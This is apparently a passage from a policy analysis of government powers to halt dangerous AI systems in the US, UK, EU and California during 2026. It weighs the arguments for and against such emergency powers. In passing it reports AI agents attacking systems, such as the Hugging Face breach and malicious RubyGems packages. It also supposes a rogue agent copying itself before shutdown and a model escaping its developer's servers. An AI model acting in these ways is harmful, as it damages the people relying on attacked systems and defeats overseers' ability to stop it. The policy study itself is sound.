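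The Defense Production Act's strongest power is to demand information, which is why Biden used it. Anyone who wilfully ignores a demand risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. To halt a model, a president would have to stretch the Act's power to allocate facilities, perhaps by claiming a data centre's computing time for government work. A court could well reject that, because Congress created the power to secure supplies, not to prevent accidents.

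To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president must declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The act might let a president cut a foreign developer off from American cloud services, but it is poorly suited to a model escaping from an American company's own servers. The act also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok.

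Britain's act goes furthest. It lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare has happened or is about to happen. Such damage includes disruption to health services, energy, money or communications. The regulations must be urgently needed, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. They lapse within seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

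A minister could probably use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to order a data centre to shut down, but ministers cannot use it before an emergency to require the preparations Sobel wanted. No government used the act's emergency powers in its first two decades. In 2020 ministers asked Parliament for a separate Coronavirus Act instead.

Existing law explains the refusals fairly well in Washington. The Super Intelligence Force's charter confines it to existing authorities, and officials have restricted models without any new statute. Chi Onwurah reminded MPs in the Commons debate of 16 June that the American government had withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The evidence for this explanation is thin in Britain, where the official refusal, as LBC quotes it, does not mention the Civil Contingencies Act.

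### SB 1047 against SB 53

The two Californian bills make a good comparison because they had the same author and computing threshold, and both went to the same governor while the same party was in power.

The main change was a lighter burden on companies. Lawmakers dropped the requirements for a shutdown capability and yearly audits, along with the ban on dangerous releases, and a legislative committee attributed later cuts to opponents' concerns. Anthropic moved from qualified approval to support. This is strong evidence that cost to companies and their consent affected which measures were adopted, stronger than a count of which bills passed.

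The comparison isn't conclusive, because other things had changed as well. Newsom now had recommendations from an expert group he had convened, so he could sign without seeming to reverse his veto. Trump had also revoked Biden's order, which gave California more reason to act alone. SB 53's trigger was more exact too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of an exact trigger from that of a low cost.

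In 2026 Illinois enacted the yearly audits that California had dropped, even though the specialists in the study by Romanosky and colleagues had ranked mandatory audits near the bottom. This counts against a strict version of the cost argument. Lindblom's argument explains it better, because Illinois took a template that two states had already enacted and added one duty, with a start date of 2028.

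The specialists also correctly thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, and the study advised decision-makers to concentrate on measures that did not depend on the federal government.

### The shutdown amendments against the government's clause

In Britain, Sobel proposed his shutdown power as an amendment to the Cyber Bill, and Lord Clement-Jones later revived the idea. The government proposed its clause on AI agents as an amendment to the same bill. Both measures had a bill to amend, so that cannot explain why only the shutdown power failed.

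It does help explain the government's speed. Ministers tabled the clause a week after Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that they were considering how the bill could deal with loss of control. By contrast, Labour's separate AI bill still had no text after two years.

The trigger explanation fits these cases poorly, because the measures with ministerial support had the looser triggers. Sobel defined his emergency much more carefully than the government defined a "loss of oversight or control", and the Cyber Bill's directions rest on the still broader idea of national security.

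A simpler explanation is who proposed each measure. Ministers, who normally command a Commons majority, supported the information clause and opposed the shutdown power. Another amendment that MPs discussed on 16 June helps to test this explanation. Like part of PauseAI's proposal, it would have set a 72-hour deadline for passing technical details of AI incidents to AISI. It was a narrow measure that placed no new duty on any company and stopped nothing. But it came from outside the government and apparently did not make it into the bill, since four months later Narayan was still considering how officials could learn from AI incidents.

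Sponsorship alone does not explain why the measures fared differently, because ministers still had to choose which ones to sponsor. The spokesperson who rejected the kill switch cited jurisdiction. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported a similar concern from others, that Britain would still depend on foreign technology. But London is Europe's largest data centre market, as Sobel told MPs, so a British shutdown order would have had data centres to cover. The government's own clause may well also apply to foreign developers through the rules on suppliers.

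Jurisdiction more clearly fails to explain the general pattern. Most leading developers are American, and many are based in California. If governments enacted halting powers wherever they could enforce them, Congress and California should have been the first to do so.

### How the European Union enacted a power to restrict models

The European Union shares most of Britain's jurisdictional problem but still adopted a broad power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by limiting a model's access to the European market.

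The Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a systemic risk, roughly a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before doing so. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

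Article 93 of the EU AI Act contains a power to restrict a model, but it is slow for an emergency because it depends on a request, an opportunity for the company to respond and, in the end, a fine. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, presents the EU as an example of doing without a "red button". That is true only of the provision it discusses, Article 55, which covers testing, security and incident reports.

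Reporting is faster. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Following the code is one way for developers to show that they comply with the act's binding duties.

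The EU probably managed this because it already had a bill under way. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so legislators could add rules on general-purpose models during negotiations, and they finished the bill in 2024. Industry consent is a poor explanation, since companies lobbied hard against those rules, and France, Germany and Italy argued in late 2023 for leaving such models to codes of conduct.

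The EU can also threaten to shut developers out of a very large market. Britain could copy the law, but it would not have the same leverage, and a developer might leave. But the EU act largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it would be hard to use against an unreleased prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face breach. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has yet used the act to restrict a model.

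China has gone further by requiring providers of generative AI that can influence public opinion, since August 2023, to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese rules have so far mainly targeted content and ordinary security harms, so this broad power is not a plan for a catastrophe.

### The revoked federal rule against the state laws

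Trump ended Biden's reporting duty on his first day back in office, even though it met every part of the definition of a narrow measure, cost little and blocked no activity.

The state laws use the same computing threshold and also mainly require information, but they are statutes, which made them harder for a president to cancel. Trump had been able to cancel his predecessor's instruction in a day. When he tried to undo the state laws, including SB 53, with an executive order in December 2025, they remained in place because federal law generally cannot override such laws without an act of Congress, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

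Measures set in statute can also be repealed quickly. New York repealed the RAISE Act's bar on dangerous releases within months, without any change of governor. Democrats control all three states, so no hostile successor has yet tested their laws. By 4 December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months, about as long as Biden's duty had operated before it ended.

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) argues that a reform lasts when it changes the interests around it, for example because organisations invest in it and would lose something if it ended. The American testing institute had OpenAI's support, whereas the reporting duty gave companies little in return, and no company is known to have fought for it. The state laws may be building stronger support, because developers have now published safety frameworks and set up reporting channels, but it is too early to tell.

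The federal example also weakens any claim that information measures are safe from rejection because they are mild. An administration that considers any federal duty on AI companies a burden on innovation can reject a reporting requirement as readily as a licensing requirement.

### What incidents changed

Official activity increased after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Within about four months, American agencies published practices for incidents involving agents, companies signed the White House accord, Britain proposed its clause and Newsom published his recommendations. Miller, an outsider, writes that the breach is widely seen as the reason for the British clause, which is consistent with the timing.

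The incidents had less effect on the kind of measure governments chose. The UK government rejected the shutdown power two months after the breach, when attention to rogue agents was already high. The following month it promised another £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Most of these measures built on an existing institute, an existing bill, or the existing practice of asking companies for voluntary commitments.

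The foreign affairs institute Chatham House found the same pattern in earlier crises, when existing mechanisms were used more often than new ones were created. It cites an American draft for phasing down a group of greenhouse gases, which was ready years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Similarly, British officials had already drafted legislation for an influenza pandemic, which helped Parliament pass the long and sweeping Coronavirus Act in six days.

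*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, describes policy as changing little for long periods, with occasional sudden bursts. If this is right, a rejected shutdown clause may still have some value, because someone could propose it again after a worse event. Newsom's recommendations of November 2026 are the nearest example so far, since they revive and strengthen an idea he had once vetoed.

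The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which became public on 27 November, is harder to interpret. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that Burnham told MPs three days later that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who credits the attack and AISI's letter with finally getting Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The two came within days of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Burnham responded with a cabinet committee and a diplomatic plan, but no new power.

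### The case for emergency powers

Supporters of a halting power argue that ministers need to have it before an emergency, because passing a law during one would take too long. The Coronavirus Act took six days to pass, even though Parliament rushed it and a draft already existed. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, and an AI system might do its damage in hours.

Under the New York and Illinois laws, a developer could file a fully compliant report within 72 hours and leave the dangerous system running, and those reporting rules would give officials no power to make it stop. Companies may have good reasons to act on their own, but they also face competitors, as the company does in Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario. A government order to stop would ease some of that competitive pressure, particularly if rivals received the same order.

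There is also an argument for discretion, since a law that listed every trigger would probably miss the emergency that actually happened. Creating a power before it is needed also gives companies and officials a reason to prepare for its use.

Opponents can answer that the delay lies in identifying the system responsible, which has to happen before a minister can halt it. During the July attack, nobody understood that OpenAI's agents were responsible. According to TechRadar, researchers also blamed a swarm of OpenAI agents for more than 2,000 malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a public software library.

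After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, for example, the government had by 30 November publicly named neither the attackers nor the AI tools they used, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). If officials did not know privately either, they would have had to guess which data centre to close under a power like Sobel's. But defenders can disconnect their own systems without waiting for new legislation, and officials took the department's services offline. Similarly, on 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down their own websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP.

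That reply is a convincing case for securing good information before building a halting power, which is of little use without it. It does not show that the power is unnecessary. A hospital can go offline for a day, but not for as long as an uncontrolled system keeps attacking. No incident in 2026 tested what happens when a company knows its system is dangerous and refuses to stop it.

### The case against them

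The most serious objection to sweeping powers is that they could be abused. A president or minister with the power to shut down AI companies could use it, or threaten to use it, against one that had criticised the government or favoured a rival. The Trump administration's treatment of CAISI's director and of Anthropic's models already gives grounds for concern. Emergency powers also tend to stay in force for a long time. President Carter declared the first emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in November 1979, over Iran, and his successors kept renewing it for more than four decades.

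The usual safeguard against abuse of emergency powers is to write limits into the law. Chatham House recommends that contingency powers start automatically when defined conditions occur, allow only temporary restrictions on operations, and remain subject to courts and strict transparency. Britain's 30-day limit on emergency regulations is an existing example. Such limits would reduce abuse but not eliminate it, because a company can suffer great damage in the days before a judge hears its case. Refusing to legislate does not remove the risk either, because it leaves governments to stretch export controls or national security directions, which they wrote for other purposes and which may protect a company less than a new law would.

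The next objection is that officials would make mistakes. Suppose they receive 1,000 alarming reports a year, of which two are real emergencies. They order a halt in both of those and, by mistake, in 1 per cent of the rest. About ten of their twelve orders would then be wrong, even though they had judged 99 per cent of the harmless cases correctly.

Each mistaken order could do serious harm. The TechRadar article points out that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting down everything to stop one agent could do more harm than the agent. This is a good argument against closing a whole data centre, but a much weaker one against a narrow order to revoke one agent's credentials or suspend one model, which is close to what the article recommends companies do themselves. The article also argues that no shutdown power would have prevented the incidents of 2026,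 but the purpose of such a power would be to limit the damage once an incident had begun. Lieu's bill lets officials choose between slowing, restricting and switching off a system, so a mistaken order need not be disastrous.

Evasion is a harder objection to answer. A developer might move its most dangerous work to a country without such a power, criminals would ignore the order, and a thief with a copy of the weights could run the model anywhere. A rogue agent might have copied itself before anyone acted. Even a cooperative company can fail to find every copy, as OpenAI did in July. Supporters reply that a partial stop might still give hospitals another day to repair their systems.

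Companies could also evade a halting power by reporting less. A developer that expects a report to bring a shutdown order has a reason to describe the event as minor, or to avoid finding out how serious it was. An emergency power could then weaken the reporting it depends on. Governments can reduce this risk by counting an early report in a company's favour. The EU's code begins to do this by not treating a report of a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. Governments can also give the reports to technical staff who have no power to order a halt, but companies would know that those staff would have to pass the information on in a real emergency.
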